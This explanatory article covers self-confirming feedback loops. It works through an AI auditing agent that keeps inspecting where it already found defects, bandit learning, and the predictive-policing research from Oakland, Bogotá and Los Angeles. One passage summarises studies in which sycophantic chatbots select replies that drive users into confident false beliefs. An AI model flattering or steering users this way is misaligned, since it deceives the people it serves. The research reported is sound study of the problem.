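# Self-confirming loops when autonomous agents choose what they observe next

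## What is a self-confirming loop?

A self-confirming loop is a cycle in which an agent's belief determines what it observes, and those observations leave the belief in place whether or not it is true. The agent may be a person, a firm or a program. A program's "belief" may simply be the estimate it acts on. Autonomous AI agents, most of which now run on a language model, are especially vulnerable to these loops because they choose their own next step, such as which file to open, which search to run or which experiment to try. An agent bases each choice on what it already believes, and that choice determines which facts it can observe next.

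### An audit that supports itself

Suppose a company sets an agent to find defects in two components of its software, billing and login. In each component, one file in ten contains a defect, but nobody knows this. The agent starts by inspecting 20 files from each and finds three defects in billing and one in login. This gap is weak evidence that billing has more defects, because two equally defective components would differ by two or more in about four out of ten such trials.

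From then on, the agent has 40 inspections a round and takes the seemingly sensible approach of dividing them in proportion to the defects it has found so far. Those defects are split three to one between billing and login, so billing gets 30 inspections and login gets 10. At the true defect rate, an average run then goes as follows.

| Round | Files inspected (billing / login) | Defects found | Running total |
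|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 20 / 20 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| 1 | 30 / 10 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 2 |
| 2 | 30 / 10 | 3 / 1 | 9 / 3 |
| 3 | 30 / 10 | 3 / 1 | 12 / 4 |
| 10 | 30 / 10 | 3 / 1 | 33 / 11 |

The ratio stays the same, but the number of recorded defects grows. By the tenth round the log lists 33 defects in billing and 11 in the other component, and a manager who reads it will conclude that billing is worse, with far more confidence than the first four defects could justify. The agent found more defects in billing because it looked there three times as often.

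Real results would vary more than the table shows, and that variation would not correct the imbalance. Ten inspections of login turn up nothing about a third of the time. If that happens in round one while billing yields its usual three, the tally becomes six to one and login gets only six inspections in the next round, which turn up nothing more often than not. Chance can also shift the tally towards login. On average, though, each round leaves the shares where they were, and nothing pulls them back towards an even split. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police patrols with the same arithmetic, that of drawing coloured balls from an urn.

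### The four links

The audit goes wrong in this way only if four conditions hold. First, the agent's belief determines its choice, because it uses the tally so far to decide where to inspect. Second, that choice determines what the agent sees, since opening a billing file reveals only billing defects. Third, the agent gets no evidence about the option it passed over, so the log doesn't include defects in unopened login files. Fourth, the agent updates its belief without accounting for how it chose its data, adding up defects without considering how many files it opened to find them.

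Breaking any one of these links changes the outcome, and remedies for self-confirming loops differ mainly in which link they break. If the agent split its inspections evenly, regardless of the tally, the average score after ten rounds would be 23 to 21, and the early imbalance would be getting harder to distinguish from chance. If every billing test also exercised the login code, the choice of component would no longer determine what the agent sees. Unprompted customer reports of login faults would provide independent evidence, meaning observations whose collection does not depend on the agent's beliefs. The agent could also keep its inspections as they are and divide each component's defect count by the number of files opened. By round ten that gives 33 defects in 320 billing files and 11 in 120 login files, or 10.3 and 9.2 per cent, both close to the true rates.

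They are not equally strong, however, as a small change to the audit shows. Suppose the agent calculates defect rates correctly but always inspects the component with the higher estimated rate. After the first look, the estimates are 15 per cent for billing and 5 per cent for login, so all 40 inspections in the next round go to billing. The billing estimate then falls, on average to 11.7 per cent after one round and 11 per cent after two, and settles near the true rate of 10 per cent. It is very unlikely ever to fall below 5 per cent, so the agent will almost certainly never inspect login again, and the login estimate will stay at 5 per cent, based on only 20 files. The agent ends up with an accurate estimate for billing but still believes login has half the defect rate, and better arithmetic cannot correct that belief without more login inspections.

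Park and Puranam (2020), in *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do*, give an even simpler example of what they call self-confirming biased beliefs. An agent believes that option A is worth 50 and option B is worth 100, when A is actually worth 150. It picks B, receives the 100 it expected, and has no reason to revise its beliefs. If it had overrated A instead, it would have tried A and discovered the error. The errors that last are therefore underestimates of options the agent avoids.

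On their account, the only ways out are to make the agent act against its own beliefs or to give it evidence that its own actions did not produce, even though the loop has four links. This seems right for an agent that has stopped looking at login altogether. But the audit that divides its inspections in proportion still receives some login files, so a better update is enough to break the loop.

Park and Puranam also tested the outside-evidence route in simulation. Two learners, neither starting with better knowledge, chose repeatedly among 50 options and nearly always took the one they currently thought best. Learners who could watch each other's choices and payoffs did better than learners who worked alone. Learners who pooled their beliefs also did better at first, but later fell behind those who worked alone, because the pair soon agreed about everything and tried the same options. A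 partner appears to help as long as the partner tries different options. In a further run, every learner saw the payoffs of all the options in every period, and the advantage of having a partner disappeared within a few periods. This is only a simulation, but it isolates the cause fairly well. The learners lacked information about the options they had not chosen, and more data of the kind they already had would not have supplied it.

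### The basic terms

Selective feedback means learning the outcome only of the option chosen. It is common outside software. An employer finds out how the people it hired perform, and a lender finds out whether the people it lent to repay, but neither learns anything comparable about the people it turned away. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the decision in such cases as a gate through which new data must pass. Under its classification, there is no loop of this kind if a new case enters the records whatever the decision was, even though the dataset grows.

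Economists make a similar point using game theory, where a player's beliefs need only fit the feedback the player receives. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) proves that when feedback reveals what the other players did, whichever action the player took, only the correct belief about their behaviour fits the observations. When feedback is less informative, false beliefs can fit too. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent may take the action it believes is best, see a result that agrees with its beliefs, and so take the same action again, possibly in "perpetual delusion".

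In adaptive data collection, an agent gathers data in steps, and earlier results influence what it samples next. This can be useful, since an auditor who ignored every earlier finding would waste a lot of time. But the sample then depends partly on what the agent believed earlier, so an analyst who treats it as a random sample can draw wrong conclusions.

The standard mathematical setting for studying these loops is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know, and each time it sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. The audit is a bandit problem with two arms, in which the payoff is a defect found. An agent that always takes the arm that currently looks best follows the greedy rule, as the auditor did in the version where it abandoned login. Exploration means choosing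 an arm to learn about it rather than for its expected payoff. Inspecting login for this reason leaves fewer inspections for places where defects seem likelier, and how much a rational learner should explore is a hard question.

Many policies fall between the greedy rule and pure chance. They differ in their selection probabilities, where an option's selection probability is the chance, given the history so far, that the agent would choose it. Login's selection probability is zero after the first look under the greedy rule, but it would start at one in four under the proportional rule if the agent drew the component again for each inspection.

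An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses before an observation, and its posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the agent thinks login's defect rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 5 per cent, then opens ten login files and finds them all clean. The probability of this observation is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, under the first hypothesis, and 0.95 to the tenth power, about 0.60, under the second. The posterior probability of the 10 per cent rate is therefore 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.60), or about 37 per cent, down from 50.

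Now suppose the agent opens no login files. Under both hypotheses, the probability of seeing nothing from login is one, so the posterior equals the prior. If findings in billing aren't evidence about login, even a perfectly rational agent that never looks at login will keep its initial opinion of it. The loop doesn't require any mistake in reasoning, although an agent with a misspecified model, whose hypotheses don't include the truth, has further problems.

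### Four things often confused with it

In performative prediction, the prediction changes the world that it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that names the fastest route, which then stops being the fastest because drivers crowd onto it. A bank can face both performative prediction and selective feedback. If it charges a risky-looking customer more interest, it makes default more likely. Only refusing the loan creates selective feedback, because the bank then never learns whether the customer would have repaid. The audit is not performative, because login has the same defects whatever the agent believes about it.

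Model collapse is the degradation of generative models that train on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that such models first lose the rare cases and later bear little resemblance to the original data. Fresh real data prevents this. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proved, for a simple Gaussian model that accumulates its data, that any fixed share of real data is enough in the long run, even if nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. This remedy doesn't help the auditor, because all its data are already real. The auditor's problem differs most clearly from the one in *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023), which studied models that retrain on labels from their predecessors. There the inputs come from a fixed source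 and the labels get worse, while in the audit every label is right and the fault lies in which files are selected.

Other loops work through users' beliefs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a rational user who voices an opinion to a chatbot that picks whatever reply best supports it, and some of these users became 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people, drawn largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user. These loops need two parties, whereas a self-confirming loop needs only one agent and a world that does not adjust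 to its beliefs. The distinction is not always sharp, because Chandra and colleagues' chatbot could still mislead users, though less often, when it was restricted to true facts. The harm then came only from which facts were selected, although the chatbot, rather than the user, selected them.

Finally, a self-confirming loop differs from biased reading of evidence already in hand, because the loop can arise even when the agent weighs its evidence correctly. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in language models, using the fact that a rational agent cannot predict from its current belief which way its next revision will go. The models tested tended to move further in the direction of their initial beliefs across forecasting questions, value-laden debates and reviews of academic papers.

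Psychologists often use "confirmation bias" to cover both biased reading and the choice of tests or sources likely to agree with one's current hypothesis. It is clearer to use the term only for the choice. Confirmation bias in this narrower sense can start a self-confirming loop, since it is one way for a belief to determine what an agent observes next. There are other ways. The auditor did not have confirmation bias, but it was looking for defects and went where it had found them before.

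## What did the analysis of predictive policing show?

Predictive policing means using a statistical model of past crime to decide where officers patrol. The officers record the crimes they come across, and those records are fed back into the model to decide the next patrols. A police force that works this way is much like the auditor who divided inspections in proportion to the defects already found. The mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand, and several police forces have used such systems, so there is some evidence from real patrols to compare with it.

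### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (*To predict and serve?*, 2016) compared two maps of drug crime in Oakland, California. The first, based on police records for 2010, showed drug arrests concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. For the second, they applied a 2011 national survey of drug use to a simulated population with Oakland's demographic make-up. By this estimate, the rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city, and the number of users varied mainly with population density.

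They then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest American vendors of such systems. The algorithm is adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each square on a grid of the city has a baseline crime rate, each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its square for a while, and the squares with the highest predictions become the next day's targets. When they ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it kept selecting the places that already appeared most often in the police records. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although drug use was about as common in both groups according to the survey.

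That result assumes that extra patrols find no extra crime, so it only shows a model reproducing a skewed record, without a loop. Lum and Isaac added the loop in a second run by raising the number of crimes observed in each targeted square by 20 per cent and feeding the additional crimes into later predictions. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted squares then grew well beyond what the original data produced.

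The 20 per cent was an assumption, and no officers used these predictions on patrol. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigated PredPol's real output, pointed out that the Oakland study had not used any of that output. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum clarified that the article had simplified its description of the data, which were a version of the police department's crime reports.

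### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues modelled the long-run behaviour of such a loop. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls, red for area A and black for area B. The urn starts with one ball for each crime already on record. Each day then goes as follows.

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area of that colour.
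3. If the officer finds a crime, add one more ball of the same colour. If not, leave the urn alone.

The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of all crime and the probability that the officer goes to A tomorrow.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so that a visit to either finds a crime with probability λ. Let x be the share of red balls. Each day, the urn gains a red ball with probability xλ and a black one with probability (1 − x)λ, so when it gains a ball, that ball is red with probability x, regardless of λ. If the urn held n balls before, xn of them red, it now holds n + 1, of which xn + x are red on average, so the expected share is still x. As in the audit, nothing pulls the share back towards one half, and because each new ball shifts it less than the one before, the share eventually settles.

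If the urn starts with n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the final share of red balls is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), whose density at x is proportional to x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1). Its mean is the starting share, and it becomes narrower as the starting counts grow. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the final share averages 60 per cent and lies between about 50 and 69 per cent in 95 runs out of 100. About one run in fifty ends with A below half. Even though the two areas have identical crime, the estimate will most likely stay near the initial 60/40 split, however long the officer patrols.

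The effect of a short record also lasts. If the urn starts with six red balls and four black, A's final share still averages 60 per cent, but it ends below half in about a quarter of runs. If the urn starts with the audit's three balls and one, the first area's share ends above 90 per cent in more than a quarter of runs. When there are few balls, chance early draws change the share more, and the change persists.

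### Slightly different crime rates

Now let a visit to A find a crime with probability 10 per cent and a visit to B with probability 11 per cent. The correct share for A is 10/21, or 47.6 per cent. The next ball to enter the urn is red with probability

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

From an even split this comes to 47.6 per cent, so the new balls at first arrive in the right proportion. But once the urn reaches that share, the officer visits A slightly less often than B and also finds slightly less crime on each visit, so the probability of a red ball drops to 45.2 per cent. The model keeps counting the same difference in crime a second time through the patrols it generates. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share falls to zero with probability one, so that in the limit every patrol goes to B.

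The estimate correctly ranks B as having more crime, but it exaggerates a difference of one percentage point by placing all the crime there. Whether the patrols are wrong too depends on their purpose. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive police in proportion to its crime, which would give B 52.4 per cent. A commander who wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible would be right, in this simple model, to send everyone to B even with an accurate estimate. The exaggerated estimate would still mislead anyone who used it for other purposes, such as judging how safe the two areas are.

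The theorem also concerns an infinite run, and with rates this close the drift is extremely slow. A's count grows roughly in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, an average run would take about 1.4 million patrols for B's share to reach two thirds. So over any period that matters to a police force, two areas with nearly equal crime would behave much like two areas with equal crime, and the practical problem would be that the starting record persists.

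A wider gap in crime rates speeds up the drift. So does a shorter memory, because each discovery counts for more in a smaller urn. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with both features, using Lum and Isaac's data for three parts of Oakland. Two were the areas with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379, and the third was a randomly chosen area with only 7. Their estimated true rates were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. To imitate PredPol's reliance on recent data, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed every round. They paired the area with the most crime with each of the other two. In both pairings, over 1,000 simulated days, the runs converged on sending the officer only to the area with the most crime. They report similar results when no balls were removed, although by the arithmetic above the drift should then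 take much longer.

### Adding residents' reports

So far the urn has contained only discovered incidents, which are crimes that officers find because they are in the area. Police also receive reported incidents, which residents phone in. In the model, these reports are independent evidence because they arrive from both areas, wherever the officer has gone.

Let w_d be the weight the model gives to discovered incidents and w_r the weight it gives to reported ones, with the two adding up to one. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers crime in each area, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report it. When A's share is x, the urn gains on average

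- x w_d d_A + w_r r_A balls for A, and
- (1 − x) w_d d_B + w_r r_B balls for B.

The share stops moving when A's part of these new balls equals x. Writing Δ for w_d(d_B − d_A) and R for w_r(r_A + r_B), that condition becomes the quadratic equation

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r r_A = 0.

If A is the area with less crime, the solution at which the urn settles is

x* = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / Δ), where ν = 1/2 + R / (2Δ).

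The two busiest parts of Oakland, A and B, have rates of 2.82 and 3.69. Ensign and colleagues assume that discoveries and reports both occur at the true rates, and they weight the two equally. Then Δ is 0.435, R is 3.255 and ν is 4.241, so x* = 4.241 − 3.840 = 0.401. B ends up with 59.9 per cent of patrols, when the correct share is 56.7 per cent. This allocation implies that B has 49 per cent more crime than A, when the true difference is 31 per cent.

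Changing the weights in the same formula shows how much depends on them.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols for the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% (correct) |
| 0.1 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 100% |

Independent reports reduce the error, but only a model that ignores discoveries altogether eliminates it. With any steady flow of reports, however, the urn settles at the same proportion whatever its starting counts. If the two areas have equal crime, that proportion is one half, so even a small, steady number of accurate reports will eventually correct a 60/40 start.

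Ensign and colleagues draw a rather discouraging conclusion from the formula. The feedback does little harm when the areas have similar crime rates, but then a force has little use for predictions. (It also does little harm when nearly all the crime is in one place, which is a case where few commanders would need a model.)

### Throwing some discoveries away

Their remedy is a small change to the third step: when the officer finds a crime, they draw a second ball and add the new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. The urn then gains a red ball with probability x × λ_A × (1 − x) and a black one with probability (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, which is the true ratio of crime, however uneven the patrols have become.

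The filter discards a discovered incident more often when a patrol was more likely to visit that area. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and in each area one patrol in ten finds a crime. The officers log 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each area and discards 82 of the 100 records. It is a version of inverse-probability weighting, which keeps every record but gives less weight to those from likelier visits. Residents' reports don't go through the filter because they never depended on the patrols.

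With the filter in place, the simulated urns settled on the correct shares for Oakland, whether the data included only discoveries or reports as well. Ensign and colleagues then tried it on the PredPol algorithm. They filtered only the incidents they fed into the algorithm, which a police force could do without access to a vendor's code. They ran 300 one-year simulations of each set-up, with the algorithm training on the previous 180 days. Without the filter, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right value, even when the data included many reports. With the filter, they still fluctuated considerably, but around the right value.

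The filter works only if every area always has some chance of a visit. Ensign and colleagues ensured this by drawing the officer's destination at random, in proportion to predicted crime. In practice, deployed software has been used differently. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, describes an American police force that uses PredPol to pick the 24 map squares with the highest predicted risk in each district as patrol targets for a shift. The other squares get no directed patrol. If a square never reaches the top 24, and officers don't go there for other reasons, they discover nothing there, so the filter has no records to keep. The login component is in the same position under the greedy rule.

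It also works only if discoveries and reports both track true crime. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that their solutions might fail without it. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but residents report 13 per cent of crimes in one and 28 per cent in the other. A model that relied entirely on reports would put 32 per cent of crime in the first area and 68 per cent in the second, instead of half in each, even though patrols had no influence on the estimate.

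### When some districts report less

Those two reporting rates are for districts of Bogotá and come from a survey of about 10,000 residents. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used them in a simulation in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. They generated artificial crimes to match the share of people in each district who said they had been victims, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model much like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares where it predicted the most crime.

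Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate of all 19 districts, 18 per cent, and the lowest reporting rate, 13 per cent. On average, the model predicted only 20.4 per cent of the hot spots it should have in Usaquén, compared with 126.1 per cent in Kennedy, where victims reported 28 per cent of crimes. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past crime counts did about as badly, so the problem isn't limited to one algorithm.

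Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for unreported crime by dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because a single rate for a whole district cannot show where within it the unreported crimes took place. Finding that out would take separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

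This simulation has no patrols and therefore no loop, but it is relevant because residents' reports were supposed to fix the loop. Evidence that doesn't depend on an agent's beliefs can still be biased for other reasons. Reports also depend partly on policing. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people's willingness to report crime responds to police presence and to their trust in the police.

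More recent work tries to find such gaps in the records themselves. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each region's reporting profile with those of similar regions and flags the ones that look unusual by comparison. It does not claim to estimate the missing crime, and if a group of similar regions all under-reported, the method would presumably not flag them.

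### What happened on real patrols

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by telling Mic that it did not predict drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers" (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Akpinar and colleagues report that PredPol also said it used no arrest data, and that the original developer of HunchLab, a rival system, likewise said its crime data came from victims' reports.

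This objection is partly right. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures in which about 80 per cent of crime reports come from victims and witnesses and about 6 per cent from police on the scene. If discovered incidents carry a weight of around a tenth, the urn's long-run error for Oakland is about a third of a percentage point. Feedback from discoveries should therefore be much weaker for burglary than for drug possession. The result still holds for offences that come to light mainly because an officer was looking, and the objection doesn't address unequal reporting.

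The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, whose algorithm the trial tested. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

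The proportions of arrested people who were Black, Latino and white were similar on days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attributed this to the algorithm choosing locations more accurately, since its boxes also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent.

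The trial is decent evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not change the racial make-up of arrests over a few months, but it is poor evidence about the loop. The two methods alternated within the same divisions, and whatever officers found under either method entered the same police records. A loop would have affected both sides of the comparison, so the difference between them would not reveal it. Brantingham and colleagues say that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or discretionary offences as data.

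Jabri comes closer to observing the loop in a deployed system. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people where PredPol guided daily patrols. In November 2019 the force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes its predictions were based on, which changed the boxes that officers saw. PredPol's software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received with boxes chosen the same way that officers never saw, adjusting for each box's recent crime.

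Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per thousand boxes per shift, a drop of nearly 30 per cent, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring boxes. Calls about shots fired rose by a little over 0.5 per thousand, which is more than their average level in PredPol boxes. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose was weaker. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not clearly fall, so the racial gap widened, unlike in Los Angeles.

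Shots-fired calls were one of the inputs to PredPol's predictions. Sending officers to a box raised the number of these calls from it, which would in turn raise its predicted risk. This is most, if not all, of a self-confirming loop in a deployed system. But the serious crimes that fell were also inputs, and they fell by several times as much as the calls rose. If the predictions gave all these incidents similar weight, the overall effect of a patrol was to lower a box's predicted risk and send officers elsewhere. The urn model omits this effect because its crime rates don't depend on what the police do. Where patrols deter crime, policing is partly a case of performative prediction.

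A force can't count on deterrence, however. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a fall in crime where predictions had directed patrols. A trial in Pittsburgh found that serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the trial's designers chose serious offences whose reporting is less likely than that of other crimes to depend on police presence. Some 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests, so the patrols can have added very few arrests to the data.

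None of these field studies followed a police force for long enough to see whether its patrols became steadily more concentrated, and it is now too late to do so with PredPol. The company had almost sixty American cities as customers in 2015, according to Jabri, and around 38 in 2021, according to EFF, the digital-rights group. By then renamed Geolitica, it announced that it would cease operations at the end of 2023. According to The Markup's *predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023), its engineers went to SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, another predictive policing system, so the method did not end with PredPol.

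### Recent tests with and without an algorithm

Longer runs have still been studied only in simulations. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crimes cluster. Each simulated officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any crime there. In four of the eight scenarios, residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes.

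Feedback developed under both methods. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest average gap between police shares in Black and White neighbourhoods. Its bias grew faster, though, so it might compare less favourably over a longer run. In some scenarios the patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. This fits the urn model, in which the loop enlarges whatever difference the data contain, in either direction. The simulation treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes, so it cannot show what happens to offences that the police never hear about.

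Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and co-authors, who scattered artificial crimes at random and let PredPol's algorithm direct the patrols. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days, but none formed when Chapman and co-authors removed the feedback.

If ordinary hot-spot policing has the same problem, the problem does not depend on software. González and colleagues tested police who do this work without software in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025). According to an earlier draft of the study, the participants were 182 captains in Colombia's national police. Each captain saw the number of crimes reported in two fictitious neighbourhoods and the percentage of crimes that residents report in each, and earned money for correctly saying which had more crime. For example, if the first neighbourhood had 120 reports at a reporting rate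 of 75 per cent and the second had 100 at 50 per cent, the second had more crime, with 200 crimes compared with 160. The captains were right 77 per cent of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, and 41 per cent of the time when it didn't. When they could freely choose one extra piece of information, more than a third did not ask for the reporting rate.

In one version of González and colleagues' task, naming a city as the one with more crime raised its reporting rate by 15 percentage points in the next round, much as extra patrols might bring more crime to light. The two cities had the same underlying crime on average. When one of them had higher reporting rates from the start, 37 per cent of the captains named the same city six times in a row. Correct reasoning would have produced such a streak about 3 per cent of the time. The captains had all the information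 they needed to avoid this, so the failure was in the fourth link, updating without regard to how the data arose.

The experiment also tested a remedy similar to the filter. Some captains received advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates, others from one that used the raw counts, and all knew which they had. The correcting algorithm did not reduce the error. Captains who had mostly ignored reporting rates in earlier rounds overrode its advice in 69 per cent of the decisions where the correction mattered, compared with 18 per cent for the uncorrected algorithm.

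## Why would a rational learner stop looking too soon?

The Colombian police captains had all the numbers they needed but combined them wrongly. A learner that reasons correctly can also end up with a lasting false belief, as the auditor did about login once it stopped looking there. Statisticians and economists worked this out long before police forces bought crime-prediction software, mostly by thinking about gamblers, doctors and shopkeepers.

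### Giving up on the better option

Suppose a learner chooses between two options in every round. The safe option always pays 0.5. The uncertain option pays 1 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and it succeeds with probability 0.6, so it is the better choice. The learner doesn't know this probability, so it starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule. It follows the greedy rule and chooses the uncertain option when the two look equally good.

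With this prior, the expected success rate after s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is at least one half as long as s is at least f. The learner therefore switches to the safe option as soon as failures exceed successes. After that it sees only the safe payoff, which carries no information about the uncertain option, so it never switches back.

Let h be the probability that failures ever exceed successes. The first try fails with probability 0.4, and then the learner has already left. If the first try succeeds, successes lead by one. The lead must then disappear, which happens with probability h, and failures must pull ahead from level, which again happens with probability h. So

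h = 0.4 + 0.6h².

The two solutions are 1 and 2/3. Successes tend to outnumber failures over time, so leaving is not certain, which rules out 1. The answer is therefore 2/3 (0.4/0.6), meaning that two in three learners abandon the better option for good. Forty per cent of all learners do so after one try, and almost half do so within three.

These learners' beliefs are sensible. After one failure, a learner estimates the success rate at one third and still sees a 25 per cent chance that it is above one half, but the greedy rule gives that chance no weight.

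One remedy is to start the learner with a more favourable opinion of the uncertain option, as if it had already seen four successes. It then leaves only if failures exceed real successes by five, which has a probability of (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. The drawback is that the learner takes longer to leave when the uncertain option is worse than the safe one, although with a success rate of 0.4 it is still certain to leave eventually.

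| Imaginary successes at the start | Chance of abandoning the option if its true rate is 0.6 | Average tries before leaving if its true rate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 5 |
| 4 | 13% | 25 |
| 9 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 19 | 0.03% | 100 |

Each additional imaginary success cuts the chance of the serious mistake by a third and adds only five tries on a bad option, each losing 0.1. This is worthwhile if many rounds lie ahead, but no fixed number of imaginary successes reduces the chance to zero.

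The problem extends beyond this simple example. Researchers had long believed that the greedy rule performs badly, and Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe is the first general proof in *Bandit Social Learning*. They measure regret, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. Expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for greedy learners, but only with the logarithm of that number under the best exploring rules. The result covers Bayesian learners like the one above, and learners who are pessimistic about what they haven't tried do no better.

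Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, showed that in problems with a finite set of hypotheses, the greedy rule can get stuck when one of the hypotheses is a "decoy". A decoy makes an inferior option look best and correctly predicts that option's average reward. In the example, the hypothesis that the uncertain option succeeds 40 per cent of the time is a decoy, because it makes the safe option look best and correctly predicts its reward of 0.5. If there is no decoy, the greedy rule eventually succeeds. This is the case, for instance, when the learner knows the sum of two options' average rewards, because results from either option also reveal the other's average. Slivkins and colleagues found that decoys exist in almost all instances of several standard kinds of bandit problem, though the chance of getting stuck on one may be small.

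### The hot stove effect

Learners tend to correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, as Park and Puranam's two-option example showed. In the table, every learner facing the 0.4 option eventually leaves, while many facing the 0.6 option make a mistake they never correct.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They used it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. An option with variable payoffs is more likely to begin with a bad run, and a new option has no good record to offset one, so learners may drop such options even if they don't dislike risk. They found that slower learning, less precise learning and unreliable memory reduce the bias but also keep learners with poor options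 for longer, which is the same trade-off as in the table.

A learner can underrate an option without abandoning it completely. For example, an employer disappointed by graduates of one university may hire fewer of them without excluding them. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that in such cases a low first impression lasts longer than a high one, because fewer later observations dilute it. A plain average of the results therefore tends to be too low.

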